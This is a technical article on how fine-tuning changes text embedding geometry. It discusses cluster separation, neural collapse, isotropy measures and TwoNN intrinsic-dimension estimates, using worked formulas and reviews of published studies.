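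*Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of expressions such as "uh-huh" and "um", computed intervals for its silhouette scores by resampling the embeddings 1,000 times. Fine-tuning raised the score in most cases. Resampling duplicates some items, and the zero distance between copies slightly inflates the scores when groups are small.

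The silhouette can also be computed with the labels a model predicts. *DeformAr* (2025), which studies models that tag names in text, computes it once with those labels and once with the true ones. If the score is high for the predicted labels and low for the true ones, the model has formed clear groups but put many items into the wrong group.

### Neural collapse

In the extreme case, all members of a class end up at the same point, and the class means end up equally far apart. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named this state neural collapse and found that classifiers approach it if training continues after they classify every training example correctly.

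The usual measure of the first part, NC1, compares the variance within classes to the variance between them. Let $\mathbf{h}_i$ be an embedding, $n_c$ the number of items in class $c$, $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ their mean, $\boldsymbol\mu$ the average of the $C$ class means, and

$$\Sigma_W=\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}(\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol\mu_c)(\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\frac1C\sum_{c}(\boldsymbol\mu_c-\boldsymbol\mu)(\boldsymbol\mu_c-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top$$

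$$\text{NC1}=\frac1C\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero. Here, those are the directions in which the class means differ. With two labels there is only one such direction, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{NC1}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\|\boldsymbol\mu_+-\boldsymbol\mu_-\|^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average within-class variance along the line through the two means. For the six words, NC1 falls from 60.5 to 0.0008. Only 7% of the variance that remains within the classes lies along that line, and NC1 ignores the other 93%.

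In a real model NC1 can ignore far more. With two labels and 768 numbers per vector, it takes account of one direction out of 768. Suppose the means of favourable and unfavourable reviews are 1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between them. NC1 is 0.02 whatever happens in the other directions. The silhouette does depend on them. With cosine distance and vectors of length 1, it is roughly

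$$\frac{D^2}{D^2+2v}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the means and $v$ the total variance within a class. If the reviews don't vary in any other direction, the silhouette is 0.98. If they also vary by topic, with a variance of 0.5 in the other directions, it is 0.50. So for anyone who wants to keep the topics, a middling silhouette with a low NC1 may be the best outcome.

NC1 varies widely between tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the variance ratio in the original experiments was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet photographs.

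Fine-tuned language models may never get near collapse. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments and, separately, to judge the relation between two sentences. NC1 dropped early and then levelled off, and was still not approaching zero after more than three times the usual number of steps. However, they joined all of a text's token vectors into one vector of up to 168,960 numbers. A pooled embedding might still collapse, because individual token vectors can vary a lot while their average barely does.

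Collapse on the training data also doesn't guarantee collapse on other data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports an image classifier whose test images didn't collapse, and several settings in which more collapse in training coincided with worse performance on test data or new tasks.

Other definitions of spread can give the opposite result, so a claim that classes have collapsed should state which measure was used. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained image classifiers with ten seeds. During training, NC1 fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at the last hidden layer, while a topological measure of variability within classes rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72.

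### How label clusters moved in BERT

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) is the most detailed study of how fine-tuning moves classes of text. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned five BERT models, with 4 to 110 million parameters, on five tasks, including tagging parts of speech and sorting questions into 50 types.

DirectProbe divides the embeddings into clusters that each contain only one label and whose convex hulls don't overlap. (A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.) If there are as many clusters as labels, flat boundaries are enough to separate the labels. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty strip that fits between them.

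Where the labels were not already separable, fine-tuning greatly reduced the number of clusters. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 17 labels, the smallest model went from 3,936 clusters to 20. In the largest model, the labels of four tasks were already separable, but fine-tuning still moved every label further from its nearest neighbour.

Zhou and Srikumar also traced the cluster centres of the three closest part-of-speech labels during training and found that they moved apart in different directions. To check whether fine-tuning preserved the overall arrangement, they correlated the distances between all pairs of clusters before and after it. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers, so they conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the clusters' relative positions. That conclusion seems generous, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.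 A uniform enlargement of the whole space would also widen every gap, but it would give a correlation of 1, so the result does rule that out.

Separability is also easy to achieve when there are few points and many dimensions. One task, on the roles of prepositions, had 4,282 training examples and 47 labels, or about 91 examples per label. Any two labels together have about 182 points, and in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any split of so few points into two groups, even a random one. The wider gaps are therefore better evidence than the number of clusters. Running DirectProbe with shuffled labels would show how much of either result to expect by chance.

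Fine-tuning hurt performance in only one of the 25 combinations of model and task. When BERT-small learned to classify the functions of prepositions, the accuracy of a classifier trained on its embeddings fell from 86.26% to 85.08%. Training and test data also diverged most in this case, with the correlation between the cluster distances in the two sets falling from 0.82 to 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that the divergence may have caused the loss, but they stress that one case can't establish this. The loss amounts to about five of the 457 test examples, so another training seed could easily reverse it.

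The divergence itself was much more consistent. The correlation between training and test data fell after fine-tuning in every case where it could be computed for both versions of a model. This is a good reason to measure separation on held-out texts.

### Why another study found several regions per class

By contrast, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to recognise offensive tweets and found that each class remained split into several disconnected regions.

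They used Mapper, a method from topology that turns a cloud of points into a graph:

1. Reduce each embedding to a single number, such as its position along the direction of greatest variance.
2. Divide the range of that number into overlapping intervals. They used 40, with an overlap of 30%.
3. Cluster the embeddings in each interval, using all their dimensions.
4. Draw a link between any two clusters that share a tweet.

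A region is a set of clusters connected by links. Five people judged each tweet, and Rair and colleagues reported results by how many agreed. The last two columns give the share of regions in which at least 90% of tweets have the same label.

| Agreement | Accuracy | Silhouette | Pure by annotators' majority label | Pure by model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 95.4% | 0.83 | 81.8% | 99.5% |
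| 4 of 5 | 82.2% | 0.50 | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 61.5% | 0.44 | 31.5% | 98.0% |

Nearly every region had a single predicted label, even among tweets on which annotators split three to two. The model separated these tweets into clear groups, but the groups often didn't match the annotators' majority label.

The difference in tasks partly explains why these results differ from Zhou and Srikumar's. Parts of speech are fairly well defined, whereas "offensive" covers slurs, personal insults and political abuse, which have little in common except the label, so a model could reasonably keep them apart.

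The labels were also far from ideal for neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for collapse. In Rair and colleagues' training data, the share of offensive tweets ranged from 17% where all five annotators agreed to 45% where only three did. Training also lasted only three passes over the data, and neural collapse appears late in training. But annotator disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the classes were split into several regions even where all five annotators agreed.

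The choice of measure probably matters most. DirectProbe counts two separate clumps with the same label as one cluster if no other label lies between them, while Mapper counts them as two regions. The same embeddings could therefore have one cluster per label under DirectProbe and a dozen regions under Mapper.

The silhouettes fit this explanation. Suppose the model had collapsed all the tweets onto two points, one for each predicted label. With classes of equal size and a share $e$ of wrong predictions, the silhouette for the annotators' labels would be

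$$\frac{(1-2e)^2}{1-e}$$

This gives 0.86 for full agreement and 0.50 for four out of five, close to the reported 0.83 and 0.50. By this measure, the tweets look like two tight clusters. (For three out of five it gives 0.09, and the reported 0.44 is hard to square with a model that got 38.5% of those tweets wrong.)

Mapper may also create some of the splits itself. Its clusters could be as small as two tweets, and under some settings it discarded over a quarter of the tweets as noise. Using more intervals produced more fragments. Rair and colleagues found similar patterns with other models and with six ways of reducing each embedding to one number, but they advise reading Mapper's graphs only as comparisons. Read that way, the two studies agree, since both found fewer fragments after fine-tuning. Running Mapper on two artificial round clusters of the same size would show how many regions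 it finds when there are only two.

Fine-tuning can also leave fewer clusters that each vary in more directions, as *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found in general language models. The paper interprets the added variation as a sign that the models had learned subtler features, but merging several small clusters into one could also increase the variation.

### Testing for distinctions that the labels ignore

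A perfect separation of favourable from unfavourable reviews is compatible with losing every other distinction between them. The loss shows why. If a model had to predict both sentiment and topic, its loss for one review would be

$$-\log p(\text{sentiment},\text{topic})=-\log p(\text{sentiment})-\log p(\text{topic}\mid\text{sentiment})$$

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for detailed labels in this way. Training on sentiment alone uses only the first term, which doesn't preserve differences in topic.

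Such differences can still survive. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard image collection into five, for example by giving aeroplanes and dogs the same label. They trained a network on the merged labels until it collapsed by the usual measures, but each of the five clusters consisted of two smaller ones. A linear classifier trained with only these smaller clusters as labels identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten.

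The network mixed up merged classes that were similar, such as bicycles and motorcycles, and one of the three types of network tested didn't show the effect. If text models behave the same way, they should keep films and toasters apart but might mix up sincere and sarcastic praise.

The length of training also affects how the classes are arranged. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on invented languages. In one, each label stood for a combination of colour and shape, such as red circle, but the labels didn't indicate that red circles and red squares shared a colour. Early in training, the embeddings still grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. Later, this structure faded and the labels alone determined the arrangement. A short fine-tuning run may therefore preserve distinctions that a longer one would erase, so it's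 worth testing several checkpoints.

The test itself needs a second label that the training never used. For a sentiment model this could be topic:

1. Collect held-out reviews of, say, films, hotels and kitchen appliances, with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews for each topic.
2. Take only the favourable reviews. In both models, compute the silhouette by topic and the share of each review's ten nearest neighbours that have the same topic.
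3. Train a linear classifier to predict the topic from half of these embeddings, and test it on the other half.
4. Test the same classifier on the unfavourable reviews.
5. Repeat all this for the control runs with shuffled sentiment labels.

If the neighbours mix topics but the classifier still works, the vectors still encode topic, but the differences between topics have become too small to influence a search. If the classifier also fails, the distinction may be gone, or only a more complex classifier could recover it.

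Step 4 can detect a loss that the other steps miss. The six words are an example, where the second label is whether a word is a number.

| Pairs of words | Mean angle, base | Mean angle, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sentiment, same kind | 41° | 10° |
| Same sentiment, different kind | 98° | 16° |
| Different sentiment, same kind | 22° | 155° |
| Different sentiment, different kind | 98° | 146° |

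A trace of the distinction remains within each sentiment, where words of the same kind are still closer together. Across sentiments, sharing a kind no longer brings two words closer, and "seven" and "three" are now 130° apart. Zhao and colleagues used the same comparison, between differently labelled pairs that share an attribute and those that don't, to check that their structure wasn't just a by-product of the labels.

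Zhou and Srikumar in effect ran a second-label test on real text. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, while another of their tasks divides them into 40 functions. They fine-tuned the largest model on different tasks and measured how well its embeddings separated the functions.

| Fine-tuned on | Functions with a wider gap | Functions with a narrower gap | Average change in gap | Accuracy on functions |
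| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| preposition functions | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| preposition roles | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging moved every function closer to its nearest neighbour, but a small neural network could still identify most of them from the embeddings. A new classifier trained on such a model would be 4.5 points less accurate. A search engine's results could suffer more because it relies on the distances alone.

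## Measuring changes in direction and dimension

If fine-tuning pushes two classes far enough apart, the embeddings vary mostly along one direction, even though the model still outputs 768 or 4,096 numbers per text. Isotropy and local intrinsic dimension both describe how much of the space the embeddings use. Isotropy is how evenly they spread over all directions, and local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the points near a given point vary. Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning raises or lowers these properties, partly because they use the same names for different measures.

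### Why average cosine is a poor measure of isotropy

A set of vectors is perfectly isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction. Instead of measuring variance, many papers average the cosine similarity over random pairs of vectors, and treat a value near 0 as an even spread and a value near 1 as a "narrow cone". *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) cites a 2019 study that found averages approaching 1 in BERT and GPT-2 and concluded that their vectors form such a cone.

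For $n$ vectors of length 1 whose average is the vector $\mathbf{m}$, the average cosine over all pairs is

$$\frac{n\|\mathbf{m}\|^2-1}{n-1}\approx\|\mathbf{m}\|^2$$

Average cosine therefore depends only on how far the average vector lies from the origin, not on how the vectors spread around it. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) moved a perfectly even cloud of points away from the origin. Judged by average cosine, the cloud became increasingly uneven, although its shape never changed. Conversely, subtracting the average vector brings the average cosine to about zero whatever the shape. This matters in practice because the average vector of a real model can be very long. In GPT-2, its entries ranged from −32 to 198.

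In the six-word example, fine-tuning makes the space less even, raising the share of variance along the main direction from 92% to 98%. Many papers would instead report a more even space, because the average cosine falls from 0.33 to −0.13.

In *ChEmbed*, fine-tuning lowered the average cosine between chemistry passages from 0.570 to 0.030, and between encyclopedia passages from 0.517 to 0.163. By the formula above, the average chemistry vector shrank from about three quarters of a single vector's length to under a fifth. The passages lost some of a component they all shared, but these figures can't show whether they now use more directions. Average cosine is still worth reporting because fixed similarity thresholds depend on it.

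### The partition function and shares of variance

An older alternative uses what its inventors called a partition function. For a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and vectors $\mathbf{w}_1,\dots,\mathbf{w}_N$,

$$F(\mathbf{u})=\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i},\qquad I=\frac{\min_{\mathbf{u}\in U}F(\mathbf{u})}{\max_{\mathbf{u}\in U}F(\mathbf{u})}$$

where $U$ contains the principal directions of the data. If the vectors spread equally in all directions, $F$ is the same everywhere and $I$ is 1. If they stretch a long way in one direction, a few very large exponentials dominate the sum there and $I$ is close to 0.

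Rudman and colleagues found that this score, too, depends on the average vector and on scale. For centred vectors with a roughly normal spread, $F(\mathbf{u})$ is about $N e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along $\mathbf{u}$. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the variances and raises $I$ to the fourth power, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.06. For vectors of length 1, the score cannot fall below $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, however unevenly their directions are spread. Scores from two models are comparable only if both sets of vectors are centred and have the same scale.

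Shares of variance have neither problem. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ be the variances along the principal directions. The share of the first $r$ is their sum divided by the total. This still requires a choice of $r$, which IsoScore avoids. Rudman and colleagues define IsoScore in seven steps, but the steps simplify to

$$k=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

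Here $k$ is an effective number of directions. It equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if one direction has all the variance. For the six words, IsoScore falls from 0.17 to 0.04.

$k$ can fall even when fine-tuning removes nothing. Suppose a base model's reviews vary in 100 directions with a variance of 0.005 each, so $k$ is 100. Fine-tuning leaves all of this intact and separates the averages of the favourable and unfavourable reviews by 1 in a new direction. With classes of equal size, that direction gets a variance of 0.25, and $k$ drops to 8.7. Printing the unscaled variances for both models would show that the original 100 are unchanged and a larger one has been added, whereas the drop in $k$ alone might be mistaken for the loss of most of the information about the reviews.

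The comparison set also needs more texts than the embeddings have dimensions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) gives this condition for stable IsoScores. With only 500 texts, embeddings that vary equally in all 1,024 dimensions would appear to use only about 336.

### What the strongest directions carry

Measures of evenness don't show what role the dominant directions play. One way to find out is to remove those directions and measure how performance changes. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) did this with BERT and RoBERTa in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*. They fine-tuned both models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, training the cosine similarity of each pair to match its rating. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' similarities and the human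 ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Vectors | BERT, base | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, base | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Centred | 59.7 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 81.3 |
| Centred, without the 12 strongest directions | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Without the 700 weakest directions (of 768) | – | 82.9 | – | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning raised BERT's performance by 30 points, but its space stayed highly uneven, with a partition score of 0.00001 before and 0.004 after. Greater evenness therefore can't account for much of the improvement. Deleting the strongest directions improved the base models a great deal. BERT gained 15 points, about a third of which came from centring alone. Deleting these directions from the fine-tuned models lowered performance, so fine-tuning must have moved useful information into them.

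Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that these directions carry essential knowledge about the task. I think "essential" is too strong. The fine-tuned BERT still scored 82.1 without its 12 strongest directions, and it scored 82.9 with only its 68 strongest. Both sets include the directions ranked 13th to 68th. Those 56 might do nearly as well on their own, which would be easy to check.

Their figures for RoBERTa also show that centring can reverse the measured effect of fine-tuning. On the raw vectors, fine-tuning raised the partition score about 130-fold, from 0.0000025 to 0.00033, making them much more even by this measure. On the centred vectors, it lowered the score from 0.083 to 0.0061, making them much less even.

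The deletion test works just as well for a sentiment model. If deleting the strongest direction mixes up favourable and unfavourable reviews but leaves film reviews as far from toaster reviews as before, that direction encodes sentiment and little else. Deleting a few random directions is a good control.

### Does the training objective explain the difference?

Fine-tuning spread the variance of the vectors from the historical-text model in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* far more evenly across directions. For old book titles and patents, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. The average similarity between a text and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.974 to 0.655.

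This model was trained with SimCSE, a contrastive method that needs no labels. The model encodes each text twice, with small random differences, and treats the two vectors as a positive pair and every other text in the batch as a negative. With batches of 32, each step pushes every text away from 31 others, which should spread the texts out. Rajaee and Pilehvar's objective only fitted the similarity between the two sentences in each pair to the pair's rating.

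The objective could explain the difference, but the two studies also measure different things. One reports shares of variance for whole texts, and the other reports partition scores for token vectors. BERT's partition score also rose, though it stayed low.

Better evidence comes from Tsukagoshi and Sasano, who measured several models on the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts. BERT-large had an IsoScore of 0.02 or 0.10, depending on the pooling, while a version fine-tuned with SimCSE had 0.16. They also gave five embedding models different instructions. With the same weights and texts, gte-Qwen2 had an IsoScore of about 0.08 under retrieval instructions and 0.005 under classification instructions. For all five models, the embeddings were spread less evenly under classification and clustering instructions than under those for retrieval or sentence similarity.

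Classification also needs very few directions. The same model lost little accuracy when Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only 8 of its 3,584 numbers per text. Retrieval needed about 512 to limit the loss to 1.5 points.

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. Tight classes and evenly spread embeddings are in general incompatible, because the silhouette score improves when members of a class move together and isotropy improves when they move apart. With $C$ equally large classes in complete neural collapse, the effective number of directions is $C-1$, which is 1 for two sentiment labels.

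The effect may therefore depend on how many groups the loss keeps apart, rather than on whether the loss is contrastive. SimCSE treats every text as its own group. A contrastive loss with sentiment labels has only two groups, so I expect it to make the space less even, much as a classifier head would.

Other studies don't fit a simple rule either. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model contrastively on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions. Anisotropy (unevenness) fell from 0.126 to 0.012, but the effective rank, another estimate of how many directions the vectors use, stayed the same. *REZE* (2026) kept the usual contrastive loss but restrained task-specific departures from the base model, and the resulting embedding space was more even than with the loss alone. In *Meaning at the Planck scale?*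 (2024), average cosine fell by about 0.1 during the first pass of further training BERT on physics texts without a contrastive loss.

None of these studies fine-tuned the same base model on the same texts, once with each kind of loss, and compared the results with one measure. That experiment would need few resources, and until someone runs it, the objective is only the most likely explanation.

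### Local intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

Isotropy describes the space as a whole, so a space can be even overall and still have few dimensions locally. The wire of a tangled spring may fill a box quite evenly, but an ant on the wire can only walk forwards or backwards, so the local intrinsic dimension is 1. Variance can also be uneven without lowering the intrinsic dimension. Rudman and colleagues tested two-dimensional clouds of points with up to 75 times as much variance in one direction as in the other, and a standard estimator of intrinsic dimension gave 2 for all of them.

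Most studies of fine-tuning use the TwoNN estimator or a relative of it. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derived it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between a point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points vary in $d$ directions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. Suppose the second neighbour is at distance $r_2$ and the density is constant nearby. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$, and the chance that it is closer than $r_2/\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. Therefore

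$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>\mu\right)=\mu^{-d}$$

The result does not depend on the density of the points, which is the method's main attraction. The distances to the first and second nearest neighbours become more alike as the dimension increases. The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first in two dimensions, 7% further in ten, and only 0.7% further in a hundred.

To estimate $d$ from data:

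1. For each point, find the distances to its two nearest neighbours and compute $\mu_i=r_2/r_1$.
2. Sort the $N$ ratios from smallest to largest. The share of ratios up to the $i$-th is $F_i=i/N$.
3. Discard the largest 10%.
4. Plot $-\log(1-F_i)$ against $\log\mu_i$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of $d$.

A common shortcut is to divide $N$ by the sum of all the $\log\mu_i$. Step 3 protects against outliers. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very long tails, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6.05 without it and 22.16 with it. On a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they got 2.01 either way.

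*Less is More* uses TwoNN to measure local dimension in language models. The researchers sampled 7,000 texts, computed the token vectors, removed duplicates (which have a distance of zero) and drew 60,000 tokens. For each token, they ran TwoNN on only the neighbourhood of its 128 nearest tokens, then averaged the estimates.

### Where the dimension fell

In the RoBERTa experiment described earlier, the team trained the model to predict hidden words in 10,000 dialogue examples. On held-out dialogues, the dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. If the values are roughly normal, the average token in the fine-tuned model had a lower dimension than 88% of tokens in the base model. The dimension barely changed on Reddit comments and Wikipedia. When the team fine-tuned on Reddit instead, the dimension fell clearly on Reddit and hardly changed on the dialogues. So the effect depends on which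 texts the model trained on, and isn't specific to one dataset.

In a second experiment, closer to sentiment analysis, the team fine-tuned BERT with a classifier head to recognise seven emotions in dialogue, using four seeds. The dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out data rose strongly, a standard sign of overfitting. The dimension changed in the same way on the training data, so it might indicate overfitting without any held-out labels.

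I wouldn't choose a checkpoint by this signal yet. The average score with each emotion counted equally kept improving until about the third pass, and stopping at the lowest dimension would have missed that gain. The score that gives common emotions more weight began to fall after the second pass. The team measured dimension only at the end of each pass, so the lowest dimension could have occurred anywhere in the first two passes.

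In another task, tracking what a user wants during a dialogue, the dimension was a better guide than the loss to when accuracy stopped rising. The held-out loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, but accuracy kept rising until about 25,000, when the dimension also levelled off.

### Where it rose, and how both can be true

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* found that intrinsic dimension instead rose in nine of ten general language models. The rise started a little past the middle layers, alongside the drop in the number of clusters mentioned earlier. Its authors fine-tuned the ten base models on ten datasets of instructions, code, mathematics and questions, one dataset at a time, with 1,000 examples each.

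The paper describes this as a higher dimension inside each cluster. However, it estimated the dimension over the pooled texts of all ten datasets, and about nine tenths of those texts came from datasets the model hadn't trained on. In *Less is More*, the dimension fell only on the training domain. In one case, after GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia, it rose on both the dialogues and the Reddit comments.

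Averaging can therefore explain why the two results differ. Suppose ten equally large datasets all have a dimension of 10, and fine-tuning lowers it to 7 on the training dataset and raises it to 11 on the other nine. A pooled estimate is roughly the harmonic mean, which is 10.4, so the dimension seems to have gone up. One model in the large study was examined more closely, and its results fit this account. Texts from its training dataset, or from similar ones, generally moved closer together, while texts from the others became harder to tell apart. As noted earlier, merging clusters can increase the variation within them.

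The studies also measured different vectors. *Less is More* used the vectors of every token, whereas the large study used one vector per text, taken from the last token of the instruction. Fine-tuning could make the token vectors in a dialogue vary in fewer ways while making the vectors for whole dialogues vary in more ways.

Dimension can also rise for reasons other than pooling. *Freeze, Diffuse, Decode* (2025) examined a model fine-tuned on a small dataset of peptides (short proteins) to predict which of them kill bacteria. The average local dimension among active peptides rose from 6.18 to 7.57, with increases for all six species of bacteria. The paper links such rises to overfitting on small datasets, which is consistent with the later stages of the emotion experiment. But it measured local dimension by the effective number of directions $k$ within neighbourhoods, and $k$ can rise just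 because variance becomes more evenly spread across existing directions. Contrastive training may also raise the dimension. In Tsukagoshi and Sasano's comparison, the SimCSE version of BERT had a TwoNN dimension of 27, against 18 or 21 for the original.

For a sentiment model, it is most informative to estimate the dimension separately for film reviews, other reviews and unrelated texts. If the dimension fell only for film reviews, that would suggest specialisation. If it rose for unrelated texts, it would be worth checking whether their clusters had merged.

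### Keeping the settings fixed

A TwoNN estimate depends on the number of points used. Facco and colleagues tested it on points from a flat sheet, with tiny random noise added in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2, the sheet's true dimension. With many more points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise determined their distances, and the estimate rose. With very few points, it fell towards 1. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets and looking for a range of subset sizes over which it stays constant.

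In *Less is More*, small neighbourhoods gave much more varied dimension estimates than large ones. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 768 numbers in an embedding also changed the estimated dimension by more than 1, over a third of the fall in the emotion experiment. Dropout left on by mistake could have a similar effect.

Vector length can distort the estimate even more. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) examines the tables that hold a language model's starting vector for each token. Earlier work had found that the dimension of these tables rose from 27 to 122 as models in the Pythia family grew. But the tables contain some very short vectors. In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, while a very short vector is only about 1 away from every ordinary one.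 Both nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore short vectors at almost the same distance, and TwoNN gives a high estimate when those two distances are nearly equal. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates fell to between 10 and 17 for every size of model.

Scaling all vectors to length 1 had nearly the same effect in most models, and it's the easier fix for a before-and-after comparison. Without such a fix, fine-tuning that only shortened a few vectors could look like a large rise in dimension. Scaling didn't work for GLM-4.7 because its table has 485 almost-zero vectors that all point the same way, and scaling turned them into a cluster of near-duplicates. It's therefore worth removing duplicates again after scaling.

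A dimension of 7.25 in one paper therefore can't serve as a target for another model, and *Less is More* treats its values as relative. Only the change between two models can be interpreted, and only if both estimates use the same texts, number of points, neighbourhood size and scaling. The comparison also needs the same estimate from the runs with shuffled labels.

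## Finding changes nobody was looking for

Someone who suspects that fine-tuning has changed how a model embeds numbers can embed a list of numbers with both models and find out in minutes. An unsuspected side effect is harder to find because there is no obvious list to embed. People tend to check items they already have in mind, and the test texts often resemble the training texts. Averages and two-dimensional maps, the usual ways to get an overview, can hide the local changes that matter here.

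### Checking only what you suspect

While developing the Embedding Comparator, Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who use embeddings in machine learning, computational biology and the digital humanities. Eleven compared models by picking items and reading their nearest neighbours. They picked words or proteins they knew about, cases they expected to be hard for the model, or items at random. Six saw this ad hoc choice as a problem because they might miss unexpected results or look as if they had cherry-picked their examples.

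Several also distrusted the alternatives. One had given up t-SNE, which draws embeddings as a two-dimensional map, because anyone who adjusted it for long enough could get the picture they wanted. Another, who had compared books from different centuries using separately trained models, hesitated to use Procrustes alignment again because it had supported the expected conclusion only some of the time. Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation exactly, so the inconsistency probably came from the models or from the choice of words to align.

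Spot checks are a poor way to find rare changes. Suppose fine-tuning has unexpectedly changed 7 words out of 6,000, and someone checks $m$ words at random. The chance of missing all seven is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{6}\frac{6000-m-i}{6000-i}\approx\left(1-\frac{m}{6000}\right)^{7}$$

With 40 words, the check finds at least one of the seven about 4.6% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding one, you would have to check about 2,090 words, over a third of the list. Even then, a single odd word looks like a fluke. The chance that 40 random words include two or more of the seven is below 0.1%. (Common changes are a different matter. If a tenth of all words had changed, 40 would include at least one of them 98.5% of the time.)

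If we rank all 6,000 words, finding a change doesn't depend on luck, as long as the score detects that kind of change. Drift misses "good" in the six-word example, and neighbourhood overlap with *k* = 10 misses the names of the twelve months, which move together. It's therefore safer to rank by several scores and read the top of each list.

### Does ranking help people find more?

Boggust and colleagues tested their tool, the Embedding Comparator, on 15 people with experience of comparing embeddings. They compared word vectors trained on books from 1800–1810 with vectors trained on books from 1990–2000. Each participant spent half the session using the tool and half using a programming notebook with ready-made code for drawing maps and listing neighbours. The order was random.

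| Average per person | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first insight | 1:16 min | 8:13 min |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about the cause of an insight | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Nine participants using the notebook started from words they expected to differ and rarely found anything unexpected. One wrote code to compare neighbour lists, much as the Embedding Comparator does, but the code was too slow for more than 40 words.

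The differences are large, but they mostly concern speed. The researchers counted as an "insight" any remark that an item, or a type of item, had a meaningfully similar or different representation in the two models. They also counted seeing meaningful clusters in a map, and they didn't check whether the remarks were true. Seven participants made the correct but unsurprising observation that "aids" had gone from meaning help to meaning the disease. Every participant also compared the same two models twice, so they could reuse what they had learned the first time.

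Historical change is also easier to find than a side effect of fine-tuning. Over two centuries, typical neighbour similarity had fallen to about 18%, so almost any word had changed enough to comment on. Fine-tuning may change thousands of words as intended and a handful unexpectedly. A better test would plant a few known side effects in a fine-tuned model and count how many people find them.

### Averages and familiar texts

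A mean drift can't distinguish many small movements from a few large ones. *embComp* (2019), which describes another tool for comparing embeddings, calls a single summary value a gross oversimplification.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. Each number word can be scored by its average similarity to "good" and "great" minus its average similarity to "bad" and "awful".

| Word | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
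| --- | --- | --- |
| seven | −0.18 | 1.78 |
| three | −0.18 | −1.79 |
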